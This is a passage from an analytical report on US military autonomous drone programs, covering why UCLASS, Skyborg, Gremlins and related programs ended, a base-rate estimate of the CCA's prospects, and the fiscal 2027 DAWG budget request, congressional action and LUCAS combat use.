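The next program, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS), was supposed to turn the demonstration into a combat aircraft. Early plans called for a long-range bomber that could get through strong air defenses. In December 2012 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the Pentagon's senior panel for approving requirements for new weapons, rewrote the plans to favor surveillance in uncontested airspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*. FlightGlobal compared the result to a modestly stealthy Predator for carriers. By then, companies had been spending their own research money on designs for nearly three years without guidance from the Navy.

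By 2014 the Navy required its UCLASS aircraft to fly for 14 hours without refueling, either on patrol or on a strike mission of more than 2,000 miles, and to carry at least one 500-pound bomb. That was about three times the range of the Navy's F-35 with a quarter of its bombload, according to Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For UCLASS*. These public requirements covered range and payload, but not how much the aircraft's software would decide in an attack.

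The argument over whether UCLASS should mainly do surveillance or strike lasted years, and GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* found that it had delayed the program. In late 2015 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, settled it by making the aircraft a tanker for crewed fighters. The Navy had planned to spend more than $3 billion developing UCLASS through 2022, according to Aerospace America. In 2016 the admiral in charge of naval aviation purchases said he was cutting the contract's mandatory requirements from "thousands" to a couple of hundred. Another admiral told USNI News that the drone would do more refueling and a little reconnaissance, with "weapons later".

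By December 2026 the weapons had still not arrived, and the tanker was also late. Defense One reported in *Navy’s drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) that the Navy first expected the MQ-25 Stingray to be operational in 2024 and now expects February 2029. The first production-model aircraft flew for two hours on April 25, 2026. On September 14 the Navy awarded Boeing $562 million for three aircraft and parts for three more, with deliveries from 2029, according to Military Times' *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract* (2026). The Navy plans for 76 aircraft, including nine test aircraft, and Janes reported that its five-year budget covers 29.

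In October the crew of the USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, used a satellite network to control a test MQ-25 more than 2,100 miles away in Illinois, according to Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that by November the Navy was preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for the first time and considering wider roles for it.

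The Navy dropped the X-47B's combat role but carried much of its ability to fly itself over to the MQ-25. According to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026), operators press a few buttons and the aircraft taxis, takes off, follows a predetermined plan and lands, while they watch and can change or abort the mission.

### XQ-58A and Skyborg

The Air Force returned to uncrewed combat jets in the 2010s, this time with an emphasis on price. Its research laboratory paid for the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a Kratos jet that takes off from a rail instead of a runway and first flew in March 2019. It was meant to fly ahead of crewed fighters, following a planned route or a pilot's orders. In December 2020 it flew alongside an F-22 and an F-35 to pass data between them, but its communications equipment lost the connection soon after takeoff. The next year it released an Altius-600,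 later one of Replicator's drones, from its internal bay, and in July 2023 AI software flew it for three hours.

The Air Force never bought a fleet of XQ-58As. It used the aircraft for testing, most recently as a stand-in for the CCA at Eglin, and chose larger jets for the job the XQ-58A might have done. The Marine Corps has been working toward its own version, so the aircraft may yet enter service, but no operational squadron is known to have it.

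Skyborg, which the same laboratory started in 2019, was mainly a project to develop autonomy software that could run on different low-cost aircraft. The Air Force hoped for an early usable version by the end of 2023. The software flew on a small Kratos jet in April 2021, on a larger General Atomics drone that June, and on two of those drones together in October. It kept the aircraft out of restricted airspace and within their limits, and it responded to commands. The Air Force then applied what it had learned to the CCA program instead of buying a Skyborg fleet. Skyborg did well as a research project because it led to a larger purchase, so "cancelled" would be a harsh description, but by 2026 no unit had a drone flying its software in regular service.

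### Gremlins

DARPA's Gremlins program, begun in 2015, was the most mechanically ambitious of the six. A transport plane would release a group of small drones outside the reach of enemy defenses, and the drones would work together to scout or jam. The plane would then catch the surviving drones in midair. Each drone was meant to fly about 20 missions. Crews would direct the group as a whole, which required about the same kind of coordination software that Replicator later bought.

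The hardest part of DARPA's Gremlins program was catching the drones in flight. The first drone flew in November 2019 and crashed when its main parachute failed to open. In October 2020 three drones made nine attempts to latch onto a C-130 transport, and all of them failed, some by inches. A C-130 finally recovered one in October 2021, though another crashed during the same series of flights. The goal had been to recover four in half an hour. No service took the program on, and DARPA did not publicly continue it. The drones held formation automatically in the tests, but the program made little progress on group missions. It therefore provides more evidence about recovering aircraft than about autonomy.

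### Predator and Reaper

General Atomics' Predator, which first flew in 1994, had much simpler software than any of these aircraft and was far more successful. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled it remotely, eventually over satellite links from bases in the United States. It was designed for surveillance, and the Air Force didn't arm it with missiles until 2001. The Air Force bought hundreds of Predators and the larger Reapers that followed, and flew them for years in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had almost no means of shooting them down.

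The Air Force resisted even remotely piloted aircraft. Hicks and Sherman quote Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense from 2006 to 2011, who could not understand why he had "such a hard time persuading the Air Force leadership" that these aircraft were part of its future. A service's reluctance is not enough to stop a drone program when, as in this case, commanders at war need the aircraft immediately and the Secretary of Defense keeps asking for them. The resistance can't have been mainly about autonomy, because the Predator had so little of it.

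### Why the programs ended

The table sorts the causes of each program's end. The entries are judgments from public evidence, and several could reasonably move by a step.

| Program | Technical failure | Money | Resistance within the services | Changed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UCAS | No sign of it | Minor | Alleged by anonymous sources | Main cause |
| X-47B | No | Stated cause | Possible | Minor |
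| UCLASS | Minor | Major | Probably contributed | Main cause |
| XQ-58A as an Air Force aircraft | Minor | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the main cause |
| Skyborg | No sign of it | Minor | No sign of it | Moved into the CCA |
| Gremlins | Major | Probably contributed | No service adopted it | Minor |

Gremlins is the only program in which technical failure was clearly important, and the problem there was mechanical. More often, the Pentagon lost interest in a working demonstrator because it had decided it wanted something else. That should worry the CCA's supporters more than a crash would, since a company can fix an autopilot quickly. But the table probably understates the technical risk, because most of the programs ended before anyone tested the aircraft's autonomy against live opponents who jammed, hid or shot back.

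Money is hard to separate from the other causes. The Pentagon could always have paid for one more drone by cancelling something else, so "lack of money" usually means that the drone ranked below other purchases. UCLASS has the best public record of why a drone ranked so low, and the argument over it has lasted a decade.

### Did Navy culture kill UCLASS?

Hicks and Sherman write that it was "generally accepted" that UCLASS met cultural resistance. Hicks, who was in the Pentagon when the Navy lowered its requirements, was surprised to see strong advocates of uncrewed systems back away from the earlier vision. For an explanation, she and Sherman cite *Innovation Lost* (2016) by Turner and Wickert, both from the Air Force and at the National Defense University. *Innovation Lost* blames the Navy and treats the case as proof that bureaucracies resist innovations that threaten the status quo. On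 this view, an organization led by fighter pilots did not want to buy a drone that would take over their main job, but a tanker posed no threat because it helped them.

The best evidence for this comes from Work, who described three schools of thought to Aerospace America. Some officials wanted a costly stealth aircraft for striking defended targets, and the Obama White House wanted a long-endurance drone for hunting terrorists. The Navy, he said, wanted a drone that would keep watch around the carrier without joining in the crewed aircraft's operations. A service eager to change how it fought would probably have asked for more. The 2017 budget that created the tanker also funded extra Super Hornets and sped up F-35 purchases, according to USNI Blog (2016), so the Navy had money for crewed combat aircraft.

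The Navy's own reasons are at least as well supported. A joint council, not the Navy alone, made the 2012 change, and a Pentagon official who oversaw uncrewed systems said at the time that the cut in strike capability was "born of fiscal realities". GAO agreed that a design emphasizing strike could be more demanding and expensive. In 2014, a Navy witness defended the 14-hour requirement to a House subcommittee as the cheapest option that engineers could be confident of building.

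Work's part in the decision is also evidence against a cultural explanation, because he had co-written a 2007 report in favor of uncrewed combat aircraft. By his account, the service chiefs and Navy officials all told him that the carriers needed stealth, and that a new stealthy drone would take longer to arrive than more F-35s. He recalled asking his critics, "What is the fastest way to get stealth on deck?" and his answer was the F-35. Work was defending his own decision, but his reasoning holds up on its own terms, since the F-35 was already in production.

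Work's case for the tanker has held up less well. He expected it to be affordable and fairly quick, and hoped it would be operational before 2026, but it will be at least three years later than that. The first three aircraft cost up to $187 million each, against about $101 million for an average F-35, although the contract also covers parts for three more and the first aircraft off a production line usually cost the most. A strike drone would probably have taken even longer and cost more, but the gap may have been smaller than Work thought.

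The Navy was also divided. According to FlightGlobal, Gary Roughead, who led the service until 2011, and many serving officers were unhappy with the weaker requirements. Outside critics pressed for a more capable aircraft. *Getting Unmanned Naval Aviation Right* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the Navy's plan "aims too low". The Lexington Institute's *How To Shoot Down A Drone* argued instead that outsiders were endangering the program by adding demands after the Navy had already made its tradeoffs. All sides wanted some kind of drone, but their dispute delayed UCLASS by years. GAO's finding that the dispute itself caused delay gives the Lexington argument some support.

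Culture probably explains why few people in the Navy fought for the strike version, while cost and the slow argument over requirements explain why it lost when it did. Cost alone probably does not explain the decision, because defense budgets later grew and, ten years on, the Navy's only carrier drone on order is a tanker. Culture alone does not explain it either, because the joint council and a known advocate of combat drones reached the same conclusion as the admirals. Hicks and Sherman allow that the decision "may have in fact charted the wisest course". Even if it did, UCLASS shows that officials can turn a combat drone into a support aircraft without ever deciding that its autonomy was unsafe or unworkable.

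### A base rate

A base rate is the share of similar past attempts that succeeded. Success here has at least two sensible definitions. A program could count as successful if it fielded any aircraft, even one with a different job, or only if it fielded an aircraft with the combat autonomy first planned, meaning software able to carry out a combat task with general human direction.

| Program | Any aircraft fielded by December 2026? | Fielded with the combat autonomy first planned? |
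|---|---|---|
| J-UCAS | No | No |
| X-47B | No | No |
| UCLASS, now the MQ-25 | Not yet, due in 2029 | No |
| XQ-58A | None known | None known |
| Skyborg | No | No |
| Gremlins | No | No |

None of the six programs succeeded by either definition, but six cases are too few to conclude that the next program cannot succeed. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, avoids an estimate of zero by calculating the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (programs + 2). The formula follows from treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at first, then updating on the record. The estimate is 1/2 with no record and 1/8, or 12.5 percent, after zero successes in six programs.

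The estimate is very uncertain. After *n* failures and no successes, the probability that the true rate lies below *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)^(*n* + 1). With *n* = 6, this reaches 95 percent at *x* = 0.35, so the record is compatible with a true success rate of one in three. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. A common alternative gives more weight to very high and very low rates, adding half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which lowers the estimate to 0.5/7, or about 7 percent.

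The answer changes further depending on which programs are counted. In the second column of percentages, the MQ-25 counts as a success, assuming the Navy fields it in 2029.

| Programs counted | Any aircraft, as of December 2026 | Any aircraft, if the MQ-25 arrives | With the combat autonomy first planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1/8 = 13% | 2/8 = 25% | 1/8 = 13% |
| Without demonstrators, but keeping J-UCAS | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |
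| UCLASS alone | 1/3 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| All six plus Predator | 2/9 = 22% | 3/9 = 33% | 1/9 = 11% |
| All six plus Predator and Reaper | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% | 1/10 = 10% |

Dropping the demonstrators is reasonable because nobody meant the X-47B or Gremlins to enter service as they were, so not fielding them was not a program failure. Strictly, J-UCAS should be dropped too, since the Air Force's budget document called it a demonstration. It stays in the second row because the services intended it to lead directly to a decision on an operational aircraft. The estimate rises from 13 percent to 25 or 33 percent only because fewer programs are counted. With one or two cases left, it mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption of 50 percent.

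Adding Predator raises the first estimate because the program succeeded. The table counts it as a failure under the second definition because it was never fielded with combat autonomy. Its developers never planned any, so it could be counted as delivering what they promised. That would raise the last column to 22 percent, or 30 percent with Reaper added, but it would make the definition useless because any program could pass by promising no combat autonomy.

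### Problems with the sample

The largest problem is selection. These six programs are well known largely because people still argue about why they ended, while drones that entered service quietly are easier to forget, so the list naturally has a poor success rate. Including the Predator, the Reaper and the Army's Gray Eagle, an armed relative of the Predator, would raise the first estimate to 4/11, or 36 percent. The Pentagon also dropped two early designs, the X-45B and X-46A, before anyone had built an airframe, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Adding these to the original six as separate programs would instead lower the estimate to 1/10.

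The rule also requires independent cases, and these programs were not independent. J-UCAS, the X-47B and UCLASS belong to one family, in which money, designs and people passed from one stage to the next, and a single change of mind in the Pentagon could hurt all of them. Skyborg and the XQ-58A belong to another family, which leads to the CCA. Counting families instead of programs leaves three cases and gives an estimate of 1/5, or 2/5 if the MQ-25 arrives. But the second family's result is the CCA itself, which is not yet known, so using that family to predict the CCA would be circular.

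Some of these programs are unfinished. The MQ-25 counts as a failure in 2026 but will probably count as a success in 2029, and the Marine Corps may yet field an XQ-58A. Anyone making the same assessment in 2001, before the Predator was armed, would have missed its importance.

Secret programs could raise or lower the estimate. The Air Force acknowledged the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, only in 2009, after photographs of it in Afghanistan had appeared. In 2006 Axe thought the Air Force might base its next strike drone on an existing classified aircraft. If two secret armed drones had entered service, the estimate for the six programs would rise to 30 percent, and if two had failed it would fall to 10 percent. The government has some reason to hide a working stealth drone longer than a failed one, so the public record probably looks slightly worse than the real one.

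### Whether the CCA still belongs in this class

None of the six programs had a production contract while its goal was still a combat aircraft. UCLASS reached production only after it became a tanker. The CCA program has contracts for two designs, which is good evidence that it has passed the point where most of its predecessors stopped.

Odds make it easy to calculate how much a production contract should change the estimate. An estimate of 1/8 is odds of 1 to 7. If production contracts are ten times as common among programs that go on to field an aircraft as among those that don't, the odds become 10 to 7, or 59 percent. Starting from 25 percent, the same evidence gives 77 percent. The factor of ten is a guess, and it might be lower than usual for the CCA because full government funding for production was still uncertain in late 2026. With a factor of three, the 1/8 estimate rises only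 to 30 percent.

These figures probably still understate the CCA's chances by the first definition. Two production lines are already running, so the Air Force could field a single squadron even if a later administration cut the program severely. That definition sets a low bar, though. The Air Force once planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and bought 21. A CCA fleet cut in the same proportion from 1,000 would have about 160 aircraft, and the program would still count as a success in the table despite disappointing anyone who had planned around 1,000.

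The base rate is more useful for the second definition. Production contracts for airframes are weak evidence of how much the software will do, and UCLASS lost its combat role but kept its ability to fly itself. The CCA could follow the same path without a formal cancellation if the Air Force bought the jets and then used them mainly as decoys, jammers or missile carriers under close control. An estimate of 10 to 25 percent still seems too low, and something nearer an even chance is more defensible. The Air Force has set the CCA a more modest goal than early UCLASS had, with a person keeping authority over weapons, and has already tested much of it. The choice of a main software supplier, due by summer 2027, will be an early test, because the Air Force could delay it while production continued if it were losing interest in autonomy.

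## Budgets, purchases and combat use since Replicator ended

Late funding slowed Replicator 1, and several earlier drone programs ended because the Pentagon gave other purchases priority. Budgets since August 2025 are therefore a reasonable guide to how much the department wants autonomous machines. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for Replicator's successor, more than a hundred times what Replicator 1 received in its first year. By early December, Congress had approved none of the increase.

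### From Replicator to DAWG

Lieutenant General Steven Marks, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and vice-commander of Special Operations Command, told a conference in September 2026 that all of DAWG's systems were classified, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*. The public therefore knows less about DAWG's purchases than it did about Replicator's.

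DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that looks for good technology and tests it with companies. He said the services will run many of the resulting programs. Replicator worked in much the same way. A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, buys the smallest drones. The Finnish news site Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* reports that Senator Wicker said DAWG would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats.

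Hegseth changed DAWG's place in the Pentagon again on June 29, 2026. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), issued under the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, put DAWG's programs and money under a new manager who reports to Hegseth's deputy. DAWG's staff still work within Special Operations Command, but another office directs their budget. The new manager also took over the task force that inherited Replicator 2, reuniting the two halves of Replicator. In September Hegseth chose Owen West, the director of DIU, to run the new office. DIU originally coordinated Replicator, so its director now oversees much of what DIU gave up a year earlier. The CCA is outside his portfolio, which covers only smaller aircraft.

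### The request for fiscal 2027

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. The office was barely a year old, and the request was about as large as the one for the entire Marine Corps, which The Cipher Brief puts at $52.8 billion and Verkkouutiset at $57.2 billion.

The percentage overstates the change, because DAWG's first budget was small and other offices were already buying drones. The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop. The 2027 request was about four times that, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same things.

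Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax changes by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The administration wanted to use it for $350 billion of one-time defense money, on top of the yearly budget.

According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, Hurst gave three reasons for this choice: the department would have more time to commit the money, the increase was meant to happen once, and drone technology was changing too quickly for normal budgeting. The choice was also risky because, as Breaking Defense noted at the time, Republicans might lose a chamber of Congress in the November elections, which would make a later bill unlikely.

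ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion and lists it under Drone Dominance. The Pentagon's budget briefing put the same sum under DAWG, so adding the two figures would almost certainly count the money twice.

| Purpose | Requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
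| Contested logistics, or supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would have bought uncrewed vehicles. Collaborative autonomy had a small share, $4.5 billion, but that is about 20 times DAWG's entire 2026 budget.

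### What Congress did

A budget request has no legal force. Congress usually responds with two laws each year. An authorization act sets policy and the amount a program may receive, and an appropriations act provides the money. The Pentagon then obligates the money by signing contracts, and pays it out as the work is done. The amounts can differ at every stage. For a selection of major weapons in the 2027 budget, the House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed providing $3.2 billion less, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

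Senior Republicans doubted the reconciliation plan early on. In June, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defense spending, said that another reconciliation bill with defense money was "not an option" (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). That month the House Appropriations Committee approved a defense bill with $1 billion for DAWG, matching the ordinary request. House appropriators also called the administration's funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).

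In September Marks said he did not know whether DAWG would get the full sum. He told the conference that his "greatest concern" was that the group would lose momentum if it did not get "something". The $1 billion in the ordinary budget alone would have been more than four times DAWG's 2026 funding, but less than 2 percent of what the administration had planned.

The fiscal year began in October under the same continuing resolution that held up the CCA's production money. At its 2026 rate, DAWG would have had about $45 million for the ten weeks to December 11. Continuing resolutions do not extend money from reconciliation.

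In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that gave DAWG more. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG's work, spread across the services. The summary does not make clear whether the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request. If it does, the total would be $4 billion, or about 7 percent of what the administration wanted.

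Other Republicans had given up on the larger bill. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), but he thought a smaller one might still pass to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. In early December, with only weeks left to pass a bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, President Trump insisted that his defense request "cannot be cut!" Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported, however, that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end.

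| Stage | Fiscal 2027 money for DAWG | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the ordinary budget | $1 billion | Awaiting a final spending law |
| Requested through reconciliation | $53.6 billion | No bill passed, and none likely |
| Authorized | No final figure | House and Senate still negotiating |
| In the House committee's spending bill | $1 billion | Not law |
| In the Senate committee's draft | An "additional" $3 billion | Not law |
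| Appropriated for the full year | Nothing | Continuing resolution until December 11 |
| Spent | Not public | Programs classified |

The final budget seems most likely to be between $1 billion and $4 billion. That would be far more than the $225.9 million the office received the year before, and probably enough to prevent the collapse Marks feared, but it would not pay for a force on the scale the administration had described.

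Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. Congress would have to agree to any large trade of this kind, but the Senate draft instead adds about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, which is more than it adds for DAWG.

Even if the reconciliation bill had passed, the drones might have been slow to arrive. Congress approved an earlier package in July 2025, including the money that filled the gap in Replicator's second year. Almost a year later, the department had obligated only half of that package's defense funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee controls annual appropriations and prefers them, so it has an interest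 in this argument. But drone contracts cannot start until the department obligates the money, and Replicator showed how much harm a late start can do.

### The drone memo and what the Pentagon bought

The administration's drone purchases began with the memo "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", which Hegseth issued on July 10, 2025, weeks before Replicator's deadline. In it, he ordered the military to stop treating small drones as scarce equipment. He wanted to strengthen American drone makers, arm combat units with cheap drones and train the forces to use them. He told senior officers to overcome "the bureaucracy's instinctive risk-aversion", according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026), and expected drones in all relevant combat training the following year.

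The Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program in December 2025. It planned to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov. That is roughly $2,900 each, a small fraction of the price of Replicator's Switchblades. Wicker described them as first-person-view drones, which a pilot usually steers through a video feed. The largest drone purchase in the Pentagon's plans is therefore mostly of drones that need little autonomy.

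Companies compete for the orders in trials called Gauntlets. Vector, a Utah startup, came fourth among makers of long-range strike drones in the second Gauntlet in September 2026 and won an award to build 5,000, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. That is about 1.5 percent of the program's target. Other companies placed higher, so the total on order is probably much larger, but the awards do not show whether any unit has received the drones.

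The Army aims for a million drones. It forecasts tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. At an Army conference in October, Hegseth spoke of going from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, and linked this to the reconciliation money.

The best public delivery figure comes from a different Army program, Launched Effects, which supplies drones that troops can launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground. The Army began deliveries in early 2026. By late November it had delivered nearly 1,500 of these "capabilities" to 11 divisions and three Multi-Domain Task Forces, which are units built for long-range operations. It planned to reach a twelfth division in December.

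| Program | Aim | Known orders | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | About 340,000 over two years | At least 5,000, from one award | No total |
| Army drones overall | Hundreds of thousands by 2027, eventually a million | No total | No total |
| Launched Effects | 12 divisions by the end of 2026 | No total | Nearly 1,500 |
| DAWG | Classified | Classified | Classified |

Each division or task force received about 107 Launched Effects on average, too few to last long in a major war. But the Army probably delivered more of them in under a year than Replicator 1 delivered systems of all kinds in its first 22 months. The comparison is rough because the Army's word "capabilities" could include equipment other than drones. Leaders had also ordered the Army to equip every division by a set date, which required far fewer machines than the "multiple thousands" Hicks promised.

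### A command for autonomous warfare

DAWG's future also depends on a command that Hegseth planned in the spring of 2026 but that does not exist yet. It would be a sub-unified command, a joint headquarters inside one of the existing combatant commands. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's analysis, said this would give drone warfare a lasting organization for doctrine and demand, and suggested that the large budget request was more than a one-time increase. It also warned that nearly all the new money depended on reconciliation. In April, U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had announced its own autonomous warfare command (U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

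In June, senators on the Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Ukraine's separate drone service partly inspired the proposal, Defense One (2026) reported. The command would have special authority over testing and a limited power to buy experimental weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that one staffer expected the command to eventually return the job of building drone forces to the services.

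The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on September 30 resembled the senators' idea. He said it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some of the equipping and training normally done by the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). But MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that the Pentagon did not expect to create it for another year. Until then, West's office is to prepare for the command through Project Agincourt, which brings troops and companies together to develop prototypes.

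*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill. The Pentagon could probably open a small headquarters without that money by reassigning people who already work on drones. Buying and training on the scale Hegseth described would need regular funding from a Congress that his party no longer controls.

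### LUCAS in combat

On February 28, 2026, US forces fired the LUCAS, a one-way drone modeled on Iran's Shahed, at targets in Iran. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that this was the drone's first use in combat. It was the clearest combat use of a cheap American attack drone since Replicator, and it came from neither DAWG's secret programs nor Drone Dominance.

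SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, developed the LUCAS from a target drone that imitated the Shahed so that troops could practice shooting it down. The target version can fly about 500 miles and carry up to 40 pounds. On December 3, 2025, Central Command announced Task Force Scorpion Strike, a squadron that would use the LUCAS. Thirteen days later the squadron launched one from a Navy ship in the Persian Gulf, and the drone was used in combat within three months of the announcement. Replicator took about nine months to deliver its first machines to any unit. Personnel from the special operations headquarters for the Middle East lead the squadron, which connects it to the same wider command as DAWG, but this does not show that DAWG bought the drones.

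Public accounts give little information for judging the drones' autonomy. Neither Military Times nor Airforce Technology's *US CENTCOM confirms first combat use of LUCAS drones* (2026) reports how many drones the squadron launched, how many reached their targets or who chose those targets. Central Command listed Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields as targets, but that list covers the whole operation, which also used Tomahawk missiles and crewed jets.

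Airfields and headquarters don't move, so planners could have loaded their coordinates before launch. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would be much less useful against a mobile missile launcher, which might drive away during a long flight. There is no public report of a LUCAS hitting a launcher that moved after the drone took off. Such a hit would suggest that an operator was updating the target or that software on board was finding it.

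Military Times called the LUCAS an "autonomous kamikaze drone", and Airforce Technology wrote that it can operate autonomously, but neither explained what it meant by autonomous. A drone that flies itself to a point selected by a person would normally be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The reported use therefore provides no evidence of autonomy beyond navigation to set coordinates, but it doesn't rule out more, since target-recognition software could be added without changing the airframe or the announcement.

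In August 2026 Central Command said it was setting up a second unit, Task Force Falcon Strike, with personnel from several countries. It will use one-way attack drones in the air, on the water and underwater, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). This suggests commanders found the LUCAS useful, or at least wanted more weapons like it. Members of a multinational unit must agree on who may order an attack, which probably makes it harder to hand that decision to software.

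### What the spending shows

The budget request is good evidence of what the administration wanted. Officials usually ask for less than they would like because other programs compete for the same money, so a request as large as the Marine Corps's is hard to dismiss as a gesture. But this request was easier to make because 98 percent of it was in a separate bill that might not pass, so the Pentagon did not have to cut ships, jets or troops in the ordinary budget to make room for it.

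Appropriations and contracts are a better guide to future numbers. If Congress gives DAWG $3 billion in early 2027, companies could probably deliver most of the machines in 2028, after the services have signed contracts and factories have expanded. As a rough upper limit, the $16.9 billion requested for uncrewed systems would have bought about 480,000 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, although the Pentagon planned to buy more expensive machines too.

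Those 480,000 drones could all fly to coordinates picked by people. The same budget line could instead buy fewer drones that search for their own targets. The line for collaborative autonomy is more informative because it shows that the Pentagon wants machines to coordinate, but the $4.5 billion could pay for software that divides ships among drones in one attack or for software that decides which of two beaches to defend.

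A software update can let a machine make more kinds of decisions without a new purchase, so a smaller budget would not necessarily keep decisions with people. A unit with less money for operators might rely more on software.

Staffing plans would be a better guide than the totals. In October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, pointed to a job specialty that keeps robotics skills among warrant officers, the Army's technical experts, so that they can teach others. This is mild evidence that the Army expects people to stay closely involved, but it does not show how many drones each person will handle.

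### Money, doctrine and testing

Critics worry that the Pentagon could buy drones faster than it learns to use or test them. Senate appropriators wrote that operations in 2026 had exposed the "slow and incomplete application of lessons" from modern battlefields to training and doctrine, the agreed methods of fighting. They also doubted that one-time funding could fix these problems. GAO's findings that the responsible-AI division was understaffed and reports that Replicator boats were poorly tested add to the concern.

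Marks gave a small example of the doctrine problem. Members of a special forces group in Alabama told him they were exercising with six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He wanted to pick one or two and use them across the force. A unit that keeps changing drones has to relearn the basics, which leaves less time to practice larger tactics. Marks used the example to argue for more money because he feared a funding lapse would stop work on common standards and training, among other things. He and the critics agree about the problem but differ on whether a large, quick funding increase would solve it.

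Officials reply that waiting is also dangerous. Marks told senators in March that adversaries were already fielding autonomous systems, and cited Russia's Rubicon unit, which buys drones centrally, develops tactics and trains operators outside the conventional military's doctrine (Marks). Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said that drones now change within weeks. A two-year test program might approve a drone that enemy jammers had already made useless. Hurst said that DAWG was testing systems with companies and giving the companies live feedback.

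Fast feedback from troops works well for problems that show up quickly, such as weak radios, short range or poor resistance to jamming. It works less well for rare targeting errors. A week of use can show troops whether a drone's video link works, but not whether the drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher once in a thousand attacks. Fast feedback also helps less if the software changes again before anyone has collected enough trials.

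The June memo partly addresses the concern about testing. The new portfolio manager oversees operational tests, sets safety standards and can stop a system from being fielded. But the same manager decides when systems are ready for mass production and must report regularly on production milestones. One office is therefore responsible both for buying systems quickly and for deciding whether they are good enough. It also decides what information about them to classify, so outsiders may never see a bad test result. The Under Secretary for Policy remains in charge of policy on autonomy, which leaves some independent control over weapons that choose their own targets. The portfolio manager's judgment matters more for semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior review.

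The critics are probably right about testing and less clearly right about doctrine. Armies often work out how to use a weapon only after they have it, and the squadron that flew the LUCAS over Iran will have learned things it could not have learned from a manual. Spending has also not reached the level the critics fear. Known deliveries are in the low thousands, and Congress looks likely to provide a small part of the requested money. That gives the department some time to test what it has bought, although the Drone Dominance target would still require it to take in an average of 14,000 drones a month.

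## Whether missed delivery targets count against upward creep

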